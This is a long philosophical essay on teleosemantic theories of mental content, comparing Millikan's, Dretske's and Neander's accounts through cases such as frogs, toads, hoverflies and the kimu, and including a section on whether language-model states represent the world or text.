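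Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target about one or two degrees across moves through the right part of the dragonfly's view. Their activity sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose that it hunts only mosquitoes. The mosquitoes it caught were nutritious, small enough to handle and free of poison, and each of these properties helps to explain why selection favoured the neurons. Artiga calls this vertical indeterminacy, because the competing properties all belong to one state of affairs. He calls the distality problem horizontal indeterminacy.

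"A mosquito or a pellet" is a different sort of candidate for what the dragonfly represents. Artiga points out that pellets played no part in the dragonfly's evolution, so "a mosquito or a flying pig" would fit its history equally well. Like Bergman, he thinks theorists of content may set such contrived properties aside.

Neander's antelopes show that there can be selection for a series of effects, from a greater uptake of oxygen to better grazing on higher ground. Suppose their new haemoglobin also makes their blood slightly darker. The antelopes would do just as well if we could prevent the darkening, so there was selection of dark blood but not selection for it. If we could prevent any of the other effects, the advantage would shrink or disappear, so by Sober's definition there was selection for taking up oxygen, for reaching the high pasture and for eating well. There can be selection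 for all three at once because the haemoglobin produces the later effects by producing the earlier ones.

For haemoglobin this hardly matters, since a biologist can list all the effects. The difficulty comes when we ask what counts as failure. If a drought ruins the high pasture, the antelopes go hungry even though their haemoglobin takes up as much oxygen as before, and most of us would blame the drought rather than the haemoglobin. Likewise, when the frog snaps at a pellet, its state has responded correctly to something small, dark and moving, but the frog gets no food. Whether the state is wrong depends on which link in the causal chain gives it its content. Neander chooses a link near the trigger and Millikan one near the benefit, though both accept selected-effect functions.

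In *Darwin and Disjunction*, his reply to Fodor, Lawrence Shapiro suggests a way to choose. He argues that a representational state counts as a solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that the generalisations of foraging theory depend on choosing the right ones. This seems to favour "food", because foraging theory compares prey by properties such as the energy they provide, not by how dark they look. But a biologist who wants to explain why a frog starves among motionless flies needs the other description. Shapiro's argument gives us a reason to describe the frog's problem in a particular way when we explain its diet. We would need a further reason to think that this description is also the content of the frog's state.

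### Training as selection

Some philosophers think that learning can give states functions as well. David Papineau appeals to learning in general and Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson counts a process as selection if some items last longer than others because of their effects, even if none of them copies itself. This broader notion could cover the training of a language model, a computer program that generates text. In pre-training, the first stage, the model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Patterns of activity that help the model predict the next token tend to persist.

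Suppose one such pattern is active when a passage is about grapefruit. The pattern varies with facts about grapefruit, because people who have dealt with grapefruit wrote much of the training text. It also varies with facts about the text, such as which words tend to occur near "grapefruit". Philosophers disagree about which kind of fact it represents.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some states of language models represent things in the world. For a state to represent a thing, they require that it carry information about the thing and that training have selected it for carrying that information. They think the first requirement is easy to meet, even though the information reaches the model through human writers. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. The second requirement is harder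 to meet because a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens. They answer that the model can also have an ultimate function involving the world, such as describing things accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens.

A simple calculation shows why this is controversial. Suppose that 70 of every 100 sentences that begin in a certain way end with a false word, that the other 30 end with the true word, and that the surrounding text gives no clue which will come. If a model gives the false word probability q and the true word 1 − q, pre-training penalises it on average by

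−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q) bits

This penalty is lowest, at about 0.88 bits, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the true word a probability of 90% would have a penalty of about 2.37 bits. So when the text and the world diverge, pre-training favours output that matches the text. But a model could produce that output by combining a state that tracks the truth with another that tracks how often people get it wrong, so its internal states need not all be about text.

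Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the world is often the more efficient method, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the activity to flip a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

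This intervention shows that the model uses the encoding, which a correlation could not have shown. But tracking the board is one link in a chain, as taking up oxygen is for the antelopes. By tracking the board the model predicts the moves, and by predicting the moves it reduces its penalty. Training selects for all three. The rules and the list of moves also fix the position on the board, so "this square is mine" is true exactly when the transcript has a certain complicated property. Training cannot separate the two unless a transcript misreports its game. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a note that worries about the determinacy of content are misguided if we regard theories of content as scientific explanations. They are more cautious about ordinary text, which has no fixed rules like those of a game, and think that pre-training gives states worldly contents only in limited domains, if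 at all.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a match in structure between a model's states and the world is not enough to give the states content. Whether models trained only on text represent things in the world remains an open empirical question.

Others apply teleosemantics to similar systems and conclude that their representations are about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses an algorithm that assigns each word an embedding, a list of numbers. He argues that an embedding describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. This seems right for an algorithm whose whole task concerns such contexts, but it is less clear for every state of a model that uses embeddings for much more varied tasks. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper for the 2026 International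 Conference on Machine Learning, claims more generally that the states of pre-trained language models represent statistics about which words occur together.

### Truth and the judges' approval

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on people's preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this further training gives them their strongest argument. In their simplified example, judges choose the more truthful answer in each pair, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers like those they chose. States that help the model produce true answers then survive because they carry information about the world.

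The judges' beliefs coincide with the truth only where the judges are right. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the less truthful answer in 50. The algorithm receives only the answers and the choices, so in those 50 cases it makes the less truthful answer more likely. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* therefore argues that this further training redirects the model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects on similar grounds that the model's connection to the world derives from the people who rate its answers. In his view, teleosemantics became credible through its application to organisms that selection favoured for feeding and fleeing.

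The judges' approval is more like the frog's offspring than like the fly, because it is what counts as success in the process, and nobody thinks that the frog's state means "offspring". We can still ask why the judges approved. In 950 cases they approved of the answer because they believed it, and they believed it because it was true. Truth and belief are successive links in one chain, so there was selection for matching both. The 50 mistakes show that belief is closer to the approval, but they don't show that the closer link is the content, any more than the frog's pellet shows that its state means "small dark moving thing".

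*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes defining functions without reference to training history. On this view, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose, even if those people don't know how the component works. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but forming them still counts as the minerals' function because it serves the purpose the Romans made the concrete for. In a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions, a state could have the function of carrying information about grapefruit, even though pre-training rewarded only the prediction of tokens. The paper's main argument is that researchers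 who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how it performs its present tasks.

Fodor allowed that a purpose like Granny's could distinguish coinciding properties, and language models, unlike frogs, are deployed by people with purposes. But deployment functions depend on what those people intend, and so on mental states that already have content. These functions therefore cannot explain how anything first came to have content, which teleosemantics was meant to explain for animals. Deployment functions also make content depend on how a model is used. If one company deploys a model to answer questions about food and another deploys the same model to imitate Victorian cookery books, the same pattern of activity might represent grapefruit in the first product and a way of writing about grapefruit in the second.

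Coelho Mollo and Millière have since raised the possibility that a model's states track features of the world for which we have no concepts, because its training differs so much from our own history. If so, "grapefruit" and "the contexts in which 'grapefruit' appears" could both be wrong descriptions of what the pattern represents, even if the pattern is active in nearly all the cases where either applies.

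## Theories that start from how a representation is used

Natural selection favoured frogs both for responding to small dark moving things and for getting food, so a frog's evolutionary history does not by itself determine whether its signal is about such things or about food. According to Ruth Millikan's theory, biosemantics, the answer depends on the mechanism that acts on the signal. The frog's eye sends the signal when something small, dark and moving appears, but the mechanism that shoots out the tongue helps the frog only if the thing it catches is food. On this theory, the signal is therefore about food.

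### Finding content from past successes

Millikan holds that every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. These may be two animals or two parts of one animal, but natural selection or learning must have fitted them to each other, so that each normally does its job only if the other does. To find out what a representation means:

1. Identify the consumer.
2. Find the effect for which selection favoured it.
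3. Look at the past occasions on which consumers of that type had this effect, and so helped their type to spread or survive.
4. Ask which condition had to match the representation if we are to explain those successes.

The condition you reach in step 4 is the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of Millikan's standard examples, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail. The consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. Selection favoured diving because it got beavers away from danger. It could do this only when there was danger near the splash, and otherwise it wasted energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger here, now. The time and place of the splash are part of the signal, because a splash elsewhere or an hour later means danger elsewhere or an hour later. Millikan thinks all representations belong to systems like this, in which a change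 in the representation corresponds to a change in what it represents. In the honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of the dancer's run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

A signal can mean danger on this theory even if most of its occurrences are false alarms. Suppose that only one splash in ten comes with danger, that each dive reduces fitness by one unit, and that each escape from danger adds 50. Ten dives reduce fitness by ten units and the one escape adds 50, so selection favours diving. The nine unnecessary dives do not count towards the signal's content, because they did not help to preserve the habit.

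Male hoverflies are a real example of an animal that is often wrong. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, quotes biologists who found that the males dart after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally after a female. But the male turns to intercept his target instead of flying straight at it, and the angle of his turn is right only for something with roughly the size and speed of a female.

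Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, for the way a consumer did its job on the occasions that mattered for selection. This need not be what usually happens. Most sperm never get near an egg, but their tails are still for propelling them into eggs. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, imagines bees that follow a mistaken dance and find nectar anyway, because a strong wind blows them off course or because the owner of a bee trap carries them to a good site. On Millikan's theory, such luck doesn't affect what the dance means, even if some ancestral bees had it, because the meaning depends on a single explanation that covers most past successes. That explanation starts from the fact that there was nectar where the dance indicated.

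### Why the frog's signal means food

In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. Selection favoured this consumer because it fed the frog, which it did when there was frog food at the place and time of the signal. Millikan therefore concludes that the signal means "frog food".

Every past meal was also small, dark and moving, so we need a reason to leave those properties out of the signal's content. Artiga explains that, on this kind of theory, we should take the signal's occurrence as given and ask what else explains the consumer's success. The fly's darkness and movement made the eye send the signal, but they didn't otherwise help the frog. A pale fly that somehow set off the signal would have been just as good a meal. The same reasoning excludes the light from the fly and the image on the frog's retina, so the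 theory also has an answer to the distality problem.

"Fly" is ruled out for another reason. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez quotes a 1984 passage in which Millikan asks for the least detailed explanation that still shows how the consumer succeeded, using conditions that held in as many past cases as possible. If frogs also benefited from eating beetles, an explanation that mentions flies covers too few of the cases.

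Step 2 can look arbitrary because the tongue mechanism has a series of effects. It brings a small object into the mouth and so feeds the frog. If its function were only to fill the mouth, catching a pellet would count as a success, and the signal would mean "small object". Millikan answers that the successes that matter are those that helped such mechanisms spread, and eating pellets would not have helped them spread.

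### Food and shock at the feeding site

In the enclosure, a meal adds three units of fitness and a shock subtracts one. The consumer of R is the mechanism that walks the agent to the site, and selection favoured this mechanism because it brought food. A shock came with every meal but did not help produce it, so by this procedure R means food.

The theory also excludes the blue disc, which the distinction between selection of and selection for could not do. The disc caused R, but once R was active, the disc contributed nothing further to feeding the agent. The theory excludes "food and shock" as well. That condition was true on every successful occasion, but the least detailed explanation of how the agent got fed doesn't mention the shock.

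"Harmless food" fails because no ancestor ever found food at a safe site, so safety explains none of the past successes. On Millikan's theory, R is therefore correct even when the agent walks onto the electrified floor and gets a shock, though an observer may want to say that the agent has mistaken a dangerous site for a safe one.

This depends on why the approach behavior spread. Suppose instead that the food has no nutritional value and that the shocks kill a parasite in the agent's skin. The behavior then spread because of the shocks, and R means shock. The agent could have exactly the same anatomy and behavior in both cases.

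### A second consumer

Now suppose that R also sets off a defensive reflex. As the agent steps onto the site, it draws in the soft parts of its feet, which halves the injury. The reflex takes 0.1 units each time and saves 0.5, so a visit is now worth 3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 units instead of 2. If the floor gave no shock, the reflex would take 0.1 units and save nothing. Selection therefore favoured the reflex because it limited injury, which it did only where there was a shock. When we start the procedure from the reflex, we conclude that R means shock.

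| Site where R is active | Does approaching bring a meal? | Does the reflex limit an injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Food and shock (every actual site) | yes | yes |
| Food, no shock | yes | no |
| Shock, no food | no | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

R now has two contents, one for each consumer. At a site with food and a dead floor, its content for approach is true and its content for the reflex is false. The four steps don't determine that either is the real content, because they start from a consumer and the agent has two.

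We could combine the contents into "food and shock". R would then be wrong at the site where the floor gives no shock, even though the food there was all the approach mechanism needed. Neither consumer ever depended on both conditions, so the combined content does not explain the success of either.

A case from animal communication makes the double content seem less strange. Vervet monkeys in Kenya run into trees when they hear the alarm call for leopards, look up when they hear the one for eagles and look down when they hear the one for snakes. Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that these responses determine what the calls represent, since each call is true in the circumstance where the response would help the monkey survive. If a single call made adults run into trees and infants look up, the same reasoning would give it one truth condition for adults and another for infants.

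A theory that allows R two contents is indeterminate by Bergman's (2021) definition. But this indeterminacy differs from that in the record of 100 visits, where every fact that supported food as the content supported shock equally well. Here, the agent's history connects food with approach and shock with the reflex. We can explain each behaviour by its own content, but we can no longer ask whether R is right without saying for which consumer. In a brain where one state affects dozens of mechanisms, there might be dozens of answers. Nicholas Shea's theory, a descendant of Millikan's, doesn't divide systems into producers and consumers, partly because highly interconnected systems don't separate cleanly into such parts.

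### Oxygen and other background conditions

Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that several common objections to teleological theories lose their force once we look at the details of Millikan's theory. One important detail is how the theory treats conditions that were necessary for every past success. For example, frogs have always needed oxygen to catch flies, so it may seem that the frog's signal should mean "there is food here and enough oxygen".

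Shea and Bergman reply that a condition belongs to the content only if it is specific to the representation. It must explain the consumer's success when the representation occurs, and it must not be something that is normally there anyway. In the version of the enclosure where the agent has only the approach mechanism, food alone passes both tests:

| Condition | Once R was active, did the meal depend on it? | Was it usually absent when R was inactive? |
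|---|---|---|
| Food | yes | yes |
| Shock | no | yes |
| Blue disc | no | yes |
| Oxygen | yes | no |

Millikan prefers a different reply, which starts from the producer of the signal. Bees that follow a dance need mild weather, clean enough air and a route without bee eaters. But the dancer cannot vary its dance with these conditions, and the other bees could not use such variation, so the dance does not represent these conditions. Millikan and Shea both exclude oxygen, and they agree that a condition can be essential to success without being part of what the signal means.

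### Infected flies and nearby crows

Some conditions for the frog's success are less widespread than oxygen and more closely tied to its meal. An infected fly may kill the frog, and so may a nearby crow. Neander therefore objected that Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal an absurdly detailed content, something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". She raised the same problem for the male hoverfly. A chase leads to offspring only if the female is fertile and nothing eats her before she reproduces, so on Millikan's theory the male's signal should mean all of that too.

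Millikan again appeals to the producer. The male's visual system could have the function of signalling fertile females only if it could pick them out, and it is not sensitive to any sign of fertility. Likewise, nothing that reaches the frog's eye distinguishes an infected fly from a healthy one.

Martínez replies that a signal can carry information about fertile females without distinguishing them from infertile ones. The signal only has to make a fertile female more probable. Suppose that 100 moving objects pass a male hoverfly. Ten are females. Nine of these are fertile, and eight of those nine will survive to reproduce. Another ten are males, and the remaining 80 are pebbles, birds and midges. The hoverfly's detector fires at all ten females, five of the males and 25 of the other 80 objects, or 40 firings in all.

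| Condition | Probability for any passing object | Probability when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Fertile female | 9/100 = 0.09 | 9/40 = 0.225 |
| Fertile female that will survive to reproduce | 8/100 = 0.08 | 8/40 = 0.20 |

The firing multiplies each probability by 2.5. If carrying information means raising a probability, the requirement does not limit how detailed the content can become.

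Millikan had made a narrower comparison. Among hoverflies, the detector's firing raises the probability that the hoverfly is female, in this example from 10/20 to 10/15, but among females the probability of fertility is 9/10 whether or not the detector fires. Martínez answers that, among hoverflies, the firing also raises the probability that the hoverfly is a fertile female, from 9/20 to 9/15, and he sees no principled reason to ignore this comparison.

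A defender could turn Millikan's comparison into a rule that a detail is part of the content only if the signal makes it more probable among things that fit the rest of the description. This rule excludes both "fertile" and "not infected", but its results depend on how we divide the description. If "food" means "nourishing and not poisonous", we can test "not poisonous" separately, and the frog's signal may be no better a sign of harmless insects than of poisonous ones. The rule would then exclude "not poisonous", which is part of what makes something food. Martínez reports that Millikan has also suggested accepting "fertile female" as the content and adding no further detail, but the last row of the table shows why he thinks the same argument would commit her to more.

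The objection is less of a problem for choosing between food and shock, because however many details we add about infection or crows, the approach mechanism still needed food, not a shock.

Christopher Peacocke raised the opposite worry, that the theory gives beliefs too little content. Suppose someone believes something about all stars. Some stars may be too far away ever to affect the believer. The belief would be just as useful if it were true only of the stars that can affect the believer, so perhaps it is about only those stars. Millikan answers that the meaning of such beliefs comes from ordinary cases in which every member of a group matters, such as believing that all the cookies have gone or that all the family's bicycles are in use. She adds that the mechanism that forms beliefs cannot tailor them to the facts that will later affect the believer.

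### The kimu

Paul Pietroski's objection concerns an imaginary species, the kimu. They were all colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that hour, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

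On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the mechanism that makes a kimu climb when B occurs. Selection favoured this mechanism because it got kimu away from snorf, and it succeeded because there were no snorf where the kimu were going. Once B has occurred, the redness of the flowers does nothing to keep a kimu alive. So B means roughly that there are no snorf where the kimu is going, and nothing in the kimu's brain represents red.

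Pietroski finds this conclusion hard to accept. A kimu today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one right in front of it. If somebody plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the crowd. He thinks it is far more natural to say that the kimu see red and want to see it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion and distinguishes the property that causes a representation from the property it represents. She doesn't deny that red causes B, which is what the flag shows, just as a frog's leap at a pellet shows what triggers the frog's signal. A tortoise can't see nutritional value, so she asks how it could think that there is food in a certain direction except by responding to something else. This is a good reply to the view that animals can represent only what sets off their senses. But the kimu's case is different, because the tortoise will still be hungry if the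 plant turns out not to be food, whereas a kimu can avoid the snorf without ever noticing anything about them.

In a 2001 book, Carolyn Price defends Millikan's account of the kimu, arguing that it makes better sense of what they do. She thinks that we attribute contents to make behaviour reasonable, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One answer is that wanting to see red is reason enough, as it is for people who get up early to watch the sunrise. Price's argument is also weaker for the day of the flag than for an ordinary morning. The kimu's walk into the crowd of snorf is what we should expect from creatures that like red, if B means red. If B means that there are no snorf, the walk is a mistake, and we still have to mention red to explain it.

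Withrington proposes a compromise for animal signals, in which what a signal represents must both explain the benefit to the receiver and be one of the causes of the sender's signalling. Danger meets both requirements for the beaver's signal. The same rule would leave B without content. B could not mean that there are no snorf, because their absence does not cause B, and it could not mean red, because seeing red brought no benefit.

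Another objection to Price is that scientists may not use content to make behaviour reasonable. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte argues that intuitions about such cases are a poor guide, and that we should ask whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. He and Neander both think that Millikan's theory does badly by this standard. In mainstream theories of vision, the visual system first represents surface features such as shape and movement, and only then properties that matter for survival. Millikan's theory seems to imply that, in simple cases like the frog's, vision represents only the properties that matter for survival.

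Lettvin and colleagues' experiment with the colour photograph illustrates the complaint. The fibre responded to the fly-sized object only when it moved against its background. No food was present in either case, so an explanation of the difference has to mention the movement, not "frog food". Millikan can agree that the movement caused the response but deny that the signal represents it. The complaint therefore depends on whether vision scientists need the frog to represent movement or only to respond to it.

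## Theories that start from what triggers a representation

Unlike Millikan, who starts from how a signal is used, other philosophers start from what triggers it, which makes the distality problem especially pressing for them. Most of them build on Fred Dretske's work from the 1980s.

### Dretske's indicators

On Dretske's definition, a state of type R indicates a condition C on some occasion if and only if:

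1. C holds on that occasion; and
2. given that R has occurred, the probability of C is one, provided that certain background conditions hold.

Dretske called the background conditions "channel conditions". Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, uses the example of a fuel gauge, where the wires connecting it to the tank are part of the channel. Dretske's first version, from 1981, also mentioned what the receiver of a signal already knows. He had to remove this when he turned to explaining content, because knowledge itself has content.

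According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, R can indicate C without being caused by it if the two have a common cause, but not if they go together by mere coincidence. A barometer can indicate a storm because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. In the enclosure, R could indicate food and shock if one builder had always installed the disc, food and live floor together. If the three had come together by chance, R would at most indicate the disc.

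The second clause is very strict. In the record of 100 visits, the probability of food given R was only 0.92, so R does not indicate food unless we can attribute the exceptions to a failure in the channel. If we can always explain exceptions this way, the clause excludes very little.

The first clause makes misrepresentation impossible, so Dretske takes a state's content to be what it has the function of indicating, rather than what it indicates.

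### Bacteria with magnets

Dretske's 1986 example shows why this is not enough. Certain marine bacteria cannot survive in oxygenated water. They carry tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the earth's field slopes downwards, so the pull takes them into the oxygen-free sediment on the sea floor. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygenated water and die.

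This looks like misrepresentation, and it is if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen. But they could instead have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet changes that field and the magnetosomes line up with it, so on this description they represent it correctly, even though the bacteria die.

The history of selection supports both descriptions. Ancestral bacteria survived because they reached the sediment, and they reached it by following the field. Dretske concluded that the case was not a clear example of error.

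A second sense would not solve the problem. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment by swimming away from light, and either cue produced the same inner state. The state would no longer be about the magnetic field alone, but it could still be about "this field direction or reduced light".

### Learning new signs

Dretske's remedy appeals to learning. Garson explains it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. The look of the snake and the rattle both produce the same inner state, so the state might mean "snake-shaped image or rattling noise". But if the rat also learns to recognise snakes by smell, that list of stimuli is incomplete, and further learning could extend it again. The snake is what all the stimuli have in common, whatever the rat goes on to learn. Dretske therefore held that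 a creature's representations have determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distal condition.

Philosophers have disputed this remedy since Barry Loewer's *From Information to Intentionality* (1987). An obvious objection is that the list could include every stimulus the rat could ever come to treat as a sign of a snake. The smell would then have been on the list before the rat learned to associate it with snakes, and learning would never change the list. Nobody could write out such a list, but that doesn't explain why the rat's state isn't about the stimuli on it.

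Garson answers that content has to follow function. Natural selection gave kangaroo rats a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli their learning recruits, rather than to a particular list of stimuli. This excludes "image or rattle or smell" as the content, but "whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits" still describes things at the rat's senses. Garson needs a further reason to say that the representation is about the snake, and the best one is probably that the learning was worthwhile because of snakes.

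The requirement also excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to imply that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988, though he still thought that contents which explain behaviour depend on learning. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation even where it applies.

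Learning new signs would only partly settle what R is about for the agent in the enclosure. If the marked sites also hum, and the agent learns to respond to the hum in the dark, R is no longer tied to the blue disc. But however many signs of the food the agent learns, each is also a sign of the shock, so learning them gives no reason to say that R represents one rather than the other.

### Neander's response functions

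Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure suggest a better theory. Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, keeps functions but replaces indication with causation. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations, including ones deep in the visual system that the animal may not be aware of.

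Neander's theory relies on what she calls response functions. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, which makes an animal sleepy, in response to dimming light, because for many animals this works better than secreting it at dawn or at random. Selection can therefore favour a system for responding in a particular way to a particular cause.

In the same way, selection can favour a visual system S for producing a state R when a condition C causes it to. On Neander's theory, R then means that C is present, and not that some more proximal condition is present, if:

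1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured S for producing R in response to the more proximal condition, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The first clause requires C to cause R because it is C. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes the test Neander uses for this. Suppose something with two properties, D and Q, caused R. It did so because of D and not Q if it would still have caused R had it lacked only Q, but would not have had it lacked only D.

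A pellet on a thread sets off the frog's signal, and a motionless fly does not. So flies set off the signal because they are small, dark and moving, not because they are food. No frog's visual system was ever sensitive to food as such, so selection could not have favoured frogs for that sensitivity. It favoured them for their sensitivity to small dark moving things, which were often food. The first clause therefore excludes "food" and "fly".

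The first clause doesn't exclude the light from the fly or the image on the retina, which also caused the signal. The second clause does, because the visual system responded to patterns of light as a means of responding to small dark moving things, not the other way round. The frog's signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, whereas on Millikan's theory it means "frog food".

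On Neander's theory, the frog's representation doesn't mean that the fly is uninfected or that no crow is nearby, because the frog's eye never responded to the absence of infection or crows. The theory also implies that the kimu's state B means red, as Pietroski thought it should.

On this theory, R is about the blue disc at the feeding site. The agent would respond to a disc on an empty site and would walk past food with no disc, so its ancestors can only have been selected for responding to discs. The food explains why that response spread, but R is not about the food or the shock. R is correct even when the disc is painted on a bare patch of electrified floor, where the agent finds nothing to eat and gets a shock.

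The causal test can also separate visible properties that always occur together. If everything blue in the enclosure is round and everything round is blue, we can ask whether a blue square would set R off. The answer depends on the agent's eye, and the question has an answer even if the agent never meets a blue square.

### Ewert's toads

Neander relies on experiments more than most philosophers in this debate. Her main evidence comes from Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues, who moved cardboard dummies past toads and observed which ones the toads tried to catch. They also recorded from T5.2 neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. When these neurons fire, the toad usually turns towards the object, approaches it or snaps at it.

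Collier reports that a toad's T5.2 neurons fire most in response to two kinds of moving object, though the details vary between species. One is a rectangle that moves in the direction of its longer side, as a worm does. The other is a square whose sides are no longer than 43% of the width of the toad's snout. The rectangle has much less effect when it moves at right angles to its longer side, although its size, darkness and material are unchanged and it is no more edible one way than the other.

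Real animals supply another comparison. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads, but it has the right shape and movement, so it sets off the neurons and the toad tries to catch it. The causal test gives a clear result:

| Object moving past the toad | Wormlike shape and movement? | Prey? | Do T5.2 neurons respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millipede | yes | yes | yes |
| Red earthworm | yes | no | yes |
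| Cardboard strip, moving lengthwise | yes | no | yes |
| Food with the wrong shape or movement | no | yes | no |

The wiring helps to explain these responses. R2 and R3 cells in the retina project to T5.1 neurons, which excite T5.2 neurons. R3 cells also project, along with R4 cells, to TH3 neurons, which inhibit T5.2 neurons. Whether a T5.2 neuron fires depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

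Damage to the thalamus, which supplies the inhibition, can upset this balance. A frog with this injury will try to catch an experimenter's hand and even its own limbs. Neander counts these as misrepresentations because the neurons are responding to things they were not selected to respond to. Her theory thus distinguishes the injured frog, whose visual system is failing, from the healthy one that snaps at a pellet.

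The experiments show convincingly that shape and movement, not food value, cause the neurons to fire. To conclude that the neurons also represent shape and movement, Neander needs her argument that contents should fit the scientific explanation of vision, which in the toad's case doesn't need the notion of prey. She thinks the content "toad food" seems attractive because we are used to making sense of one another's actions in everyday life.

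That is a good argument about explanations of visual processing. Ewert also wanted to explain how toads catch prey, and he describes prey as represented too, though only implicitly, "in structures of shared spatiotemporal features".

### How far out the content lies

Neander's second clause favours more distal causes over more proximal ones, but she holds that it applies only to candidates that have passed the first clause. Food does not pass, because it never caused the frog's signal by being food. On her view, then, the second clause does not select food over the small dark thing, even though responding to small dark things was a means of getting food.

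Some hidden properties do pass the first clause. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium. Toads evolved to snap at the red ones because toads need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's state. Responding to redness was a means of responding to potassium, so the second clause seems to make the state mean "potassium-rich snack". This is an awkward result for Neander, who wanted perceptual states to represent visible surfaces.

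The counterfactual test would select "red" as the content, because an insect full of potassium would not set off the state if it stayed brown. But the same test would also select the retinal image over the worm, since a worm that produced no image would set off nothing. So we cannot use the test to choose between links in a causal chain if we want distal contents. But potassium and redness are both two properties of one insect and two links in one chain, and the two parts of Neander's theory treat properties and links differently.

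The same difficulty can arise at the feeding site. Suppose that nobody painted the discs, and that the food leaks a dye which stains the ground blue. The food then causes R by way of the stain, and the second clause supports the reading on which R means "food". The agent's eye, its behaviour and the record of its visits could all be the same as when R meant "blue disc". If current in the floor lit up the disc instead, the current would also cause R, but selection would not have favoured the agent for responding to current, because doing so did not benefit it.

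Schulte's own solution starts from perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation at the senses varies. A strip one centimetre high takes up 2° of a toad's visual field from about 29 centimetres away and 32° from less than two centimetres away. The toad's T5.2 neurons can respond in both cases. An object of the right size and movement was present on all the occasions that mattered for selection, while no single retinal pattern was, so the object is the state's normal cause.

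Someone could still propose a long disjunction of retinal patterns as the content. Schulte excludes it by requiring the content to be among the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes. To avoid choosing a cause that is too distant, he adds that the content is the most immediate of the remaining causes, so the toad's state is about redness and not potassium.

Garson objects that constancy is only one way for many stimuli to produce one state, so Schulte has adopted a special case of Dretske's idea without justifying the restriction. For example, a rat can enter the same state on seeing, hearing or smelling a snake, so the state is not tied to one sense. Garson also finds the appeal to naturalness ad hoc, and says that the potassium case involves vertical indeterminacy, not distality, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect.

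Schulte can fairly say that he set out to explain perception, not every state that can be about a snake. A preference for natural contents needs a justification, but so does Garson's remedy if it is to exclude "whatever stimuli learning recruits". Schulte's solution has the advantage of working for an animal that never learns a new sign.

Balthazar raises a different problem, which is that a constancy mechanism may never have come into play while selection was shaping the animal. If an agent's ancestors always saw the blue disc in the same light and from the same ledge, then the same pattern of light was present every time, and it was as much a normal cause of R as the disc was. This holds even if their eyes could have coped with other conditions. So Schulte's solution requires both a constancy mechanism and a history in which the stimulation actually varied.

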